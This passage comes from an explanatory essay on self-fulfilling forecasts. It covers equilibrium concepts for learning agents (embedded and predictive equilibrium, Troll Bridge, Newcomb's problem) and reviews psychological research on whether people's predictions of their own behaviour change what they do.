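A copy would always match the agent's choices, while an independent player might not, so each matching round makes it more likely that the other player is a copy. In the fourth round both agents cooperate, and they keep cooperating because further matches strengthen their belief that they are playing a copy.

If the agents had initially assigned a probability of 1/11 or less to being copies of one program, they would have defected forever, because independent players who never stop defecting would always have remained a likely enough explanation of what they saw. Permanent defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, so whether the agents get 1 or 0 a round depends on their prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high initial probability because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter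 description than a universe with two different programs of similar complexity.

An agent that mistakes a stranger for a copy of itself can lose 1 by cooperating when the stranger defects. It loses this only once, because the mismatch proves that the stranger isn't a copy.

An agent can also reach the same behaviour through a false belief. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that doesn't think of itself as part of the universe but gives some probability to an environment that copies its actions. After enough matching rounds, it cooperates because it thinks this will cause the other player to cooperate. The other player is actually a separate agent that chooses at the same time, but the first agent never sees anything to contradict its belief. When agents must learn how the world responds to them, subjective Nash equilibrium and subjective embedded equilibrium allow exactly the same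 behaviour. The only difference is that an agent in subjective embedded equilibrium can treat its action as evidence of the other player's, while an agent in subjective Nash equilibrium must treat it as the cause.

### An agreed view of what would happen otherwise

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent can have its own beliefs about actions nobody takes. To remove this freedom, Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents know each other's real policies and judge deviations using the same distribution over possible universes. The distribution records how the agents are related. For example, it may contain only universes in which two agents run the same program.

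If the agents are unrelated under the distribution, every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium. If two players are perfect copies under it, mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is also an embedded equilibrium. That cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium either, in which players act on private signals from a shared source, because a player who ignores such a signal still expects the other to act on theirs and so would gain by defecting.

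Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces, even in repeated games where the players see everything and know their payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents approach the behaviour of an embedded equilibrium if the earlier assumptions hold and all the agents start with the same prior.

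In the button example, pressing L can be an embedded equilibrium if R yields 0 in enough of the universes in the agreed distribution, but not if R yields 10 in all of them. Embedded equilibrium improves on private opinion only to the extent that the agreed distribution reflects how the world works.

### When almost any behaviour is an equilibrium

These concepts have strong advantages over Nash equilibrium, which requires agents to respond optimally to what others would do in situations that never arise. Agents can't learn this from experience alone. Subjective equilibria require only what a successful learner could be expected to know. They can also explain cooperation between copies in a single prisoner's dilemma, which Nash equilibrium rules out.

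The drawback of subjective embedded equilibria is that they rule out very little once agents have to learn their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent only needs a dogmatic belief, like the swimmer's about the sharks, that departing from its policy will bring the worst possible reward forever. Meulemans and colleagues call this a triviality result and conclude that rational learning can't guarantee good behaviour without robust exploration.

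The result covers only deterministic policies. A follower that hears a forecast of 0.37 for R eventually presses both buttons and gets 1 from L and 10 from R. Its model must predict both payoffs correctly, so it can't regard L as equally good. Of the forecasts that would come true for a follower, therefore, only 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best) can belong to a subjective embedded equilibrium.

Exploration worked as a remedy for the swimmer, but *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) describes a problem, Troll Bridge, in which an agent learns the wrong lesson from exploring.

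An agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing safely. If it crosses as an experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If it crosses because it thinks crossing is best, the troll does nothing. An agent that starts out thinking that crossing is dangerous will cross only as an experiment. Every crossing then ends in an explosion, which confirms its belief, although it would have crossed safely if it had thought crossing was best.

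Starting with the right belief may not help either. The argument uses Löb's theorem, as in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to 0. It then crosses only when exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does lead to 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to 0, and it doesn't cross. abramdemski offers this as a sketch. In the comments, Paul Christiano doubts that it works, and abramdemski agrees that it needs a more thorough check.

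### Equilibrium between a model and its own data

The definition of subjective equilibrium leaves open how an agent gets its model. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* defines predictive equilibrium for agents that train a model on their own games, as in Predictive Policy Improvement. The agents are in a predictive equilibrium if none of them could predict those games better by switching to another model available to it.

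Whether an equilibrium exists depends on how much the definition demands:

- A global predictive equilibrium requires each agent's model to be the best of all those available. One may not exist, because a slight change in the data can make a very different model the best.
- A local predictive equilibrium requires only that no small adjustment would improve a model's predictions, with the data held fixed. One exists if the possible settings of each model form a closed, bounded set without gaps or dents, and if the direction of improvement varies continuously with the settings.
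- A mixed predictive equilibrium lets an agent spread probability over several models. One exists if the settings form a compact set (for lists of numbers, this means closed and bounded), and if the measure of prediction error is continuous and never infinite.

If the average of any two available models is also available, the conditions for a mixed equilibrium also guarantee a global one. No real network meets this requirement exactly, though *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* suggests that larger networks come closer.

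These theorems show that a model can agree with its data, much as Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a price forecast can agree with the price. None of the theorems concerns how much the agents earn.

The paper also connects predictive equilibrium to subjective embedded equilibrium for the case where all the agents' models are perfect on-path. Each agent's policy is then the same as its self-model, so reweighting by payoff changes nothing. This requires all the actions the agent ever takes to have the same expected payoff. The data don't constrain the model's predictions about actions the agent never takes, so the proof can assign those actions the lowest possible reward. Given these predictions, the agent's policy is a best response, as a subjective embedded equilibrium requires.

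This last step can rely on beliefs the agent doesn't hold. Suppose the agent's self-model gives R a probability of exactly 0, which reweighting can't change. The agent then always presses L, as its model predicts. If the model also correctly predicts that R would yield a payoff of 10, L isn't a best response to the agent's actual beliefs. The theorem shows only that other beliefs, equally consistent with the data, would justify pressing L.

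A forecast of exactly 0 is also fragile. If the self-model gave R a probability of one in a thousand and each round of retraining multiplied the odds by about 2.5, as happens when β is 0.1, R would become the more likely button after eight rounds. Many networks can't give any action a probability of exactly 0. If such a network can represent the payoffs, the bad forecast isn't a predictive equilibrium, because the agent's games would contain slightly more presses of R than the model predicts. But if the network gives R a tiny enough probability, R will probably never appear in the training games, so the bad forecast can survive in practice.

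### A forecast that fills a box

So far, the forecast has not affected what each button pays. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the forecast determines the payoff. A small box contains $1,000. A large box contains $1,000,000 if a forecaster has predicted that the agent will take only the large box, and nothing if the prediction was that the agent will take both. In the best-known version, the agent can't see into the large box. Suppose instead that the large box is transparent, so the agent learns the forecast before choosing.

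A follower that sees a full box takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. If the box is empty, it takes both and gets $1,000. Either forecast, one box or two, comes true, so a forecaster that aims only for accuracy can leave the follower with either amount.

Once the agent has seen the boxes, taking both always brings $1,000 more. If the forecaster again earns 1 for accuracy, "fill the box, follow" isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the agent could take both boxes and get $1,001,000. "Leave it empty, follow" is a Nash equilibrium. With the buttons, by contrast, the good forecast gave an equilibrium and the bad one didn't. Subgame perfection requires the agent to take both boxes whatever it sees. An accurate forecaster will then leave the large box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

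Now suppose the agent is committed to taking only the large box, even when it is empty. If the forecaster predicts that the agent will take both boxes and so leaves the large one empty, the agent still takes only the large box and forgoes the $1,000, which makes the forecast false. The forecaster can be right only by predicting that the agent will take just the large box, and therefore filling it.

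The Nash test misses this advantage because it holds the forecaster's move fixed while the agent considers a change of strategy. That assumption is reasonable if the forecaster can't tell what kind of agent it faces. If it can, a different policy will lead to a different forecast, which the agent should take into account when choosing a policy.

The commitment leaves the follower worse off if the forecaster makes mistakes. The error rate here is the probability that the forecaster wrongly predicts an agent with a fixed choice. A follower makes every forecast come true, so for a follower, an error means that the forecaster does the opposite of what it intended.

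| Error rate | Always one box | Always both boxes | Follower, if the forecaster intends to fill the box | Follower, if the forecaster intends to leave it empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $900,100 | $100,900 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

The committed agent does better than one that always takes both boxes as long as the error rate is below 49.95 per cent. With a well-disposed forecaster, the follower does slightly better still, because it picks up the $1,000 when the box is empty by mistake. At an error rate of 1 per cent, this adds only $10 on average, while with a badly disposed forecaster the follower gets $979,010 less than the committed agent. At that error rate, the follower would do better to commit itself unless it can expect to find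 the box full about 99 times in 100.

The comparison also depends on what the forecaster predicts. In some versions of the problem, the forecaster fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. A follower would take only the large box in that case, so an accurate forecaster has to fill it. The follower then always does at least as well as the agent that takes one box whatever it sees. The bad forecast is possible only in versions where the forecaster can make it true by leaving the box empty.

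### Choosing a policy before looking

An agent that waits until it sees the boxes to decide has an incentive to take both. It can avoid this by choosing a policy in advance and keeping to it. abramdemski proposes a way to do this with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough early probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how it acts on the improved probabilities.

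The post applies this to a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The boxes are opaque, but the agent has more computing power than the forecaster and can work out what the forecaster predicted, and so whether the large box is full. If the agent chooses its policy only after working this out, it will take both boxes, and a forecaster that understands this will leave the large one empty. If the agent chooses early enough for the forecaster to reproduce the choice, it will see that a policy of taking only the large box leads the forecaster to fill it.

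An agent that chooses in advance can also exploit a crude forecaster. Suppose the forecaster fills the box whenever it predicts at least a 95 per cent chance that the agent will take one box. The agent then does best to take one box just over 95 per cent of the time and both boxes otherwise, which earns almost $1,000,050 on average. If the forecaster instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will take one box, the agent does best to take one box every time.

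In another of abramdemski's examples, a creator builds an agent only after checking that it will predictably plant flowers. The agent finds planting a nuisance but would rather plant flowers than never have existed. Once it exists, it gains nothing by planting them, just as an agent that sees a full box gains nothing by leaving the small one. An agent that chooses its policy before working out whether it exists will choose to plant. But if the agent starts with facts from which it can infer its existence, it may not be able to choose early enough.

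The method's weak point is timing. An agent that chooses too early may have beliefs too poor to tell a good policy from a bad one, and an agent that chooses too late already knows what is in the box. abramdemski admits that the method gives no principled way to set the time and calls it a "dirty trick". Martín Soto, commenting on the post, argues that there can be no general solution, because to choose the right moment the agent would have to know which information it would be better off ignoring. It could know that only if it had already thought about the information or happened to start with the right prior.

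## Do people follow forecasts of their own behaviour?

An agent that chooses a policy in advance must keep to it later, and people often don't. Several theories of self-control hold that people's expectations of themselves affect whether they give in to temptation. Psychologists have also tested whether asking people to predict their behaviour changes it.

### One lapse as evidence of the next

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower through a process he calls recursive self-prediction. His paper *“Eyes open” self-control* starts from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over a short delay and then more slowly. For example, a reward of size A might be worth A/(1 + D) to someone who has to wait D days for it.

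Suppose that each evening a woman can either have a drink, which is worth 6 to her at once, or abstain and have a clear head the next day, which is worth 10 when it comes. This evening the clear head is worth only 10/2, or 5, so she prefers the drink. But for tomorrow evening's choice, the drink is now worth 6/2, or 3, and the clear head 10/3, or about 3.33, so she prefers to abstain. She would like to drink tonight and start abstaining tomorrow, but tomorrow she will again want to drink that night and start abstaining the next day.

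The calculation changes if she takes tonight's choice as evidence of what she will do later. Suppose she considers the six evenings after tonight. As she sees it now, abstaining on those evenings is worth 0.33, 0.50, 0.50, 0.47, 0.43 and 0.39 more than drinking, or 2.62 in total. If she expects to repeat tonight's choice on all six, then by abstaining tonight she gives up 1 now and gains 2.62. She therefore abstains, and the same calculation leads her to abstain tomorrow.

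If she instead expects to drink on the later evenings whatever she does tonight, she loses 1 by abstaining and gains nothing, so she drinks. Each expectation comes true if she holds it. A lapse can move her from the other expectation to this one, because once she sees it as a sign of further lapses, she has less reason to resist.

Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's successive motivational states. Each state would do best by giving in while the later ones resist, but giving in makes the later ones less likely to resist. Hyperbolic curves fall slowly at long delays, so distant evenings still add to what is at stake. In the example, even the sixth evening adds 0.39.

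Abstaining is worthwhile for the woman even if she is uncertain about the later evenings, as long as it raises her probability of abstaining on each of them by more than about 0.38. If she thinks that probability is 0.9 after abstaining and 0.5 after drinking, she abstains. If she thinks it is 0.8 after abstaining and still 0.5 after drinking, she drinks. A small change in how she interprets one evening can therefore change whether she drinks.

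Tomorrow she will remember that she abstained tonight, and the memory will affect what she then expects of herself. Tonight's choice can therefore influence later ones as well as being evidence about them. So she may have a reason to abstain beyond giving herself good news about her character, unlike a man who avoids smoking only because smokers tend to have a harmful gene.

As in the Pólya urn, each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. But payoffs still matter. If the drink were worth only 4, she would abstain whatever she expected to do later, while a follower would drink if that were the forecast. Her belief that one drink would lead to a week of drinking may also be false. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, she wouldn't find out, because the belief stops her from having the drink.

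### Plans that people expect to keep

Expectations can also matter because people compare what they get with what they expected. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) assume that people care about an outcome itself and also feel a gain or loss when it differs from what they expected. They call a plan a personal equilibrium if following it is the best choice for someone who expects to follow it.

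Suppose a shopper values a pair of shoes at 100, and the price is 120. She feels gains and losses of shoes separately from gains and losses of money. A gain adds its value to her total, and a loss subtracts twice its value. The table shows her total for each combination of expectation and action.

| | She buys the shoes | She doesn't buy them |
|---|---|---|
| She expected to buy | −20 | −80 |
| She expected not to buy | −160 | 0 |

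If she expected to buy, going home without the shoes feels like losing something worth 100, which counts as −200. Keeping the money feels like a gain of 120, so her total is −80. Buying the shoes matches what she expected, so her total is just their value minus their price, or −20, and she buys them. If she expected not to buy, spending the money feels like a loss, so she keeps it. Both plans are personal equilibria, although buying leaves her 20 worse off.

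Kőszegi and Rabin propose that people choose the best plan they will be willing to carry out. Sarver (2024) calls this a preferred personal equilibrium in the lecture notes *Expectations Based Ref Points*. In this example, the preferred plan is not to buy. When nothing is uncertain, a person who follows an expected plan feels no gain or loss, so the preferred plan is the one with the highest ordinary value. Gains and losses can affect the choice when prices or outcomes are uncertain.

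The proposal resembles FixDT, which also picks the best of several self-fulfilling expectations. It has a similar weakness, since it assumes the shopper can choose what to expect. If a friend has already convinced her that she will come home with the shoes, she will buy them at 120.

However, personal equilibrium is stricter than following a forecast. At a price of 160, the shopper wouldn't buy the shoes even if she had expected to, because buying would give her −60 and not buying −40. She also wouldn't press L in the two-button game, because if she expected the payoff of 1, pressing R would give her 10 plus a pleasant surprise of 9. There is a limit to how bad a plan she will carry out because she expected to, and it depends on how strongly she feels gains and losses.

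### When an accurate self-forecast does harm

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin examined how self-knowledge affects self-control. They considered people with a present bias, who multiply the value of everything in the future by a number β below 1. Duke University's *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) summarises their distinction between naive people, who wrongly believe that this bias will be gone tomorrow, and sophisticated people, who know that it will still be there.

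Suppose someone must do a task on one of four days, and the effort it takes rises from 4 to 6, 9 and then 15. Let β be one half. On the first day, a naive person compares an effort of 4 now with an effort of 6 tomorrow, which feels like 3. She puts the task off, expecting to do it tomorrow. The same thing happens on the next two days, and she ends up doing it on the last day, when it takes an effort of 15.

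A sophisticated person works backwards. She knows that on the third day she would put the task off, because an effort of 15 the next day would feel like only 7.5, less than the 9 needed to do it that day. Because she foresees this delay, she knows on the second day that her choice is between an effort of 6 now and 15 on the last day. The 15 feels like 7.5, so she does the task on the second day.

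The numbers could instead be the values of a treat that she can have on only one of the four days. A naive person waits at first because she expects to hold out for 15. On the third day she takes the treat, because 9 now beats 15 tomorrow. A sophisticated person foresees that she would give in on the third day. On the second day, waiting would therefore get her only 9, which feels like 4.5, so she would take 6. On the first day she knows that waiting would get her only that 6, which feels like 3, so she takes 4 immediately.

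| Person | Effort spent on the task | Value of the treat |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 4 | 15 |
| Naive | 15 | 9 |
| Sophisticated | 6 | 4 |

The sophisticated person's forecasts are correct in both cases, but they help her only with the unpleasant job. Foreseeing that she will delay the job gives her a reason to do it now, but she loses her reason to resist a temptation now if she expects to give in to it later. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a small present bias can do severe harm in this way.

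For example, suppose a bottle of wine is worth 1 today and gains 10 per cent in value every month for 30 months. Let β be 0.9. Waiting just one month is never quite worthwhile, since 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99. A sophisticated person knows that she would open the bottle next month if she waited, so she opens it now and gets 1. A naive person falsely expects to wait the full 30 months, and this forecast leads her to keep the bottle for 29 months, when it is worth almost 16.

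The result is reversed for unpleasant tasks, where a small bias can severely harm naive people instead. They may keep putting off a job one day at a time without ever foreseeing the total delay.

In these examples, the sophisticated person is a one-step improver with an accurate self-model. The wine drinker is right about herself, unlike the swimmer on the island, so experience would only confirm her forecast. To do better, she would need a way to limit her later choices, such as giving the bottle to a friend.

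### Sherman's self-erasing errors

In these theories, a forecast affects behaviour by changing what the options are worth. A more direct test is to ask people for a forecast and see whether they then act on it. The psychologist Steven Sherman did this in three experiments in 1980. Some people predicted whether they would agree to a request, and later received the actual request. Others received the request without making a prediction. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, report these results:

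| Request | People | Agreed without predicting | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 36 | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone | 52 | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society | 91 | 4% | 48% | 31% |

The people who predicted were poor judges of what they would have done if nobody had asked them to predict. They expected to refuse the awkward requests more often, and to volunteer much more often, than people who made no predictions actually did. But their behaviour then moved towards their predictions, which made the errors smaller, so Sherman called such errors self-erasing.

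One way to measure the shift is to assume that people follow their prediction with some probability and otherwise behave like those who made none. The results fit a probability of about 0.9 for the essay and 0.6 for the charity work. In the singing experiment, behaviour shifted slightly further than people had predicted. By this measure, Sherman's participants were close to being followers.

However, this measure only compares groups, so it doesn't show that the people who predicted "yes" were the ones who later agreed. The groups were also small, with about 18 people in each, so the whole difference in the essay experiment was only about six people.

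Other researchers found effects similar to Sherman's. Spangenberg and Greenwald describe an experiment with 81 students in which 51 per cent of those asked to predict their behaviour resisted cheating on a take-home quiz, compared with 29 per cent of those who weren't asked. In another, lapsed health club members who predicted whether they would go in the coming week averaged about ten visits over the next six months, compared with five for those who made no prediction. But a similar question had no effect on donations among 390 university alumni. The researchers suspected that the alumni saw it as an attempt to manipulate them.

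### Asking people whether they will vote

Elections offer a good test because public records show who voted. For *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (1987), Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues telephoned 60 Ohio State University students the evening before the 1984 presidential election. They asked every student about the location and opening hours of the polling place, then asked a randomly chosen 32 whether they expected to vote.

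All 32 students asked to predict whether they would vote said yes. About 87 per cent of them voted, compared with 62 per cent of those not asked. These figures leave out four students whose claims to have voted elsewhere could not be checked. Other ways of treating those four gave a difference of 23 to 25 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant by the usual test but not after a standard correction for small samples. A companion experiment on voter registration, with 62 students, found a difference of about ten points that could easily have been due to chance.

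When students said they would vote, the callers had also asked for their most important reason, so the prediction might have mattered less than the reason. *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout* (Gerber, Orlich and Smith, 2003) separated the two in a larger replication. According to *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, the researchers telephoned 1,160 registered voters in a New England town shortly before the presidential primary of March 2000. They asked some for a prediction, some for a reason to vote, some for both and some for neither.

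None of these questions had a significant effect on turnout. *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* (Gerber and Green, 2017) puts the effect of asking for a prediction at −0.1 percentage points. The population and election differed from those of 1984, so the null result doesn't prove that the earlier effect was a fluke. But the original researchers had also struggled to repeat it. *The Self-Prophecy Effect* (Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues, 1988) reports two further experiments in Seattle. In one, about 87 per cent of people voted whether or not they were asked for a prediction, which left little room for an increase. In the other, turnout was 44 per cent with a prediction and 35 per cent without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

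The largest test took place before the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania. Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan*, randomly divided 287,228 registered voters into a large group that received no call and three smaller groups that did. Callers reminded all three smaller groups about the election and appealed to their civic duty. They also asked two of these groups whether they intended to vote, and then asked one of the two when they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand.

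| Call | Estimated effect on those reached, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Reminder and prediction | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Reminder, prediction and plan | 4.1 | 1.7 |

With a standard error of 1.5, the effect of the prediction call could plausibly be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of five. This rules out an effect of 23 points in this population. Gerber and Green mention another trial from 2008 that estimated an effect of 2.2 points, which was also not significant. They conclude that the question might increase turnout slightly, but by much less than in the original study.

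The measure used for Sherman's results leads to a similar conclusion. In the 1984 experiment, asking for a prediction closed about two thirds of the gap between the share of people who would otherwise have voted and the share who said they would. *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* reports that slightly over 85 per cent of those asked in Pennsylvania said they planned to vote. Turnout among people who received no call was 43 per cent. If the people who answered would otherwise have voted at about that rate, the call closed only a twentieth of the gap.

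### The evidence taken together

Researchers now use the term "question-behaviour effect" for any change in behaviour caused by asking people about it. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (2015), Wood, Conner and colleagues combined 116 tests with nearly 55,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would do something without being asked about it, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 61 per cent.

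Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which can make the average too high. Wood and colleagues found signs of this publication bias. When they added statistical estimates of 18 missing studies, the average fell to 0.15. The effect was also smaller in the field (0.17) than in the laboratory (0.38), and smaller among non-students than among students.

Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, found an average effect of 0.14 across 94 tests. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, reviewed only randomised trials about health and found a smaller average effect of 0.06 across 43 trials. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who perform a behaviour from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent.

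In six of those trials, the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to leave out disappointing results. The average effect in these six was −0.02, compared with 0.09 in the other 37. Miles and colleagues still think the effect is probably real, because it remained in the trials with a low risk of bias, but they accept that publication bias could explain it.

The six registered trials are a poor test of self-prediction. About two thirds of their participants came from one British trial of bowel-cancer screening, whose questionnaire asked about disgust and anticipated regret as well as intentions. Another only asked students about their drinking. A simple request for a forecast might still change behaviour even if such questions don't.

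A more recent review, *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (Long, Huberts and colleagues, 2025), is more positive. It covered studies in which patients answered questions about their health or treatment. Across 13 comparisons, people who had answered questions were 1.17 times as likely to show the outcome of interest (margin of error 1.04 to 1.30). For example, if 40 in 100 patients would have attended a check-up anyway, about 47 would attend after answering questions. The comparisons came from only seven articles, and their results varied widely. Some included something besides questions, such as a motivational exercise or a device that recorded movement.

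In a commentary on *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) judged the case for using such questions in public health to be limited. The later reviews give little reason to disagree, at least for questions that only ask for a forecast.

### Are people following the forecast?

Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues suggested that people later recall their prediction and use it to guide what they do. This would make them followers to some degree, as in Velleman's theory of intention. If people have only a weak motive to do what they expect of themselves, that motive should matter most to those who are undecided. In the second Seattle experiment, the effect was significant only among people who had voted in some past elections but not others, but Gerber and colleagues did not find this pattern when they replicated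 the study.

The effect of question wording gives some further support to the idea that the forecast itself matters. Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 when researchers asked people to predict their behaviour and 0.12 when they asked about intentions. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the studies also differed in other ways.

Another explanation is social desirability. A question about voting or giving blood may make people think about what they ought to do, which could affect both their answer and their behaviour. Spangenberg and Greenwald observed that nearly all the successful experiments involved socially desirable actions. They interpreted Sherman's results the same way, since refusing to sing over the telephone avoids embarrassment. In the review by Wood and colleagues, questions about risky or undesirable behaviour had an average effect of −0.05,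 which is indistinguishable from zero.

The results for undesirable behaviour don't show whether people would follow a forecast of their own bad behaviour, because few people make one. If someone says that she won't take drugs and then doesn't, she has acted in line with her forecast, her values and other people's wishes.

People may also act as they predicted because they want to be consistent. Once they have told a caller that they will vote, they might feel uncomfortable staying at home. This is close to following a forecast, but their motive is to avoid acting against their words or principles. A private forecast that the person didn't endorse might have no such effect. Wood and colleagues asked raters to judge how uncomfortable people in each study would feel if they failed to act as predicted. The effect was no larger in studies with higher ratings. Since nobody measured the participants'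 own discomfort, this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

Wood and colleagues found little support for other mechanisms either. One theory is that predicting an action leads people to imagine it, which makes it easier to do later. If so, the effect should be larger for actions that are easier to imagine, but it was slightly smaller. Another theory is that questions bring people's attitudes to mind. The data fitted this a little better, but the theory explained almost none of the variation between studies.

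Reminders are a less likely explanation for changes in voting. Everyone in the 1984 experiment had answered questions about the polling place, so everyone had received a reminder. The reminder call in Pennsylvania had no detectable effect, and Gerber and Green report that reminders generally do little for turnout. Reminders may matter more for things people easily forget, such as medical appointments.

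Part of the effect may come from planning. In Pennsylvania, among people who were the only eligible voter in their household, the call with questions about a plan raised turnout by an estimated 9.1 percentage points, while the call that asked only for a prediction raised it by 1.1 points. Nickerson and Rogers suggest that people who live with other voters have often made a plan already. However, the pattern was unexpected, and in the other 2008 trial a planning call slightly reduced turnout.

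In all these experiments, people made their own forecasts, which reflect values, habits and plans that could have affected their behaviour anyway. To isolate the effect of the forecast, researchers could give people credible forecasts chosen at random, including some that predicted the less desirable action. People who follow forecasts would do whatever was predicted, while people who were merely thinking about their duty would tend towards the desirable action in either case.
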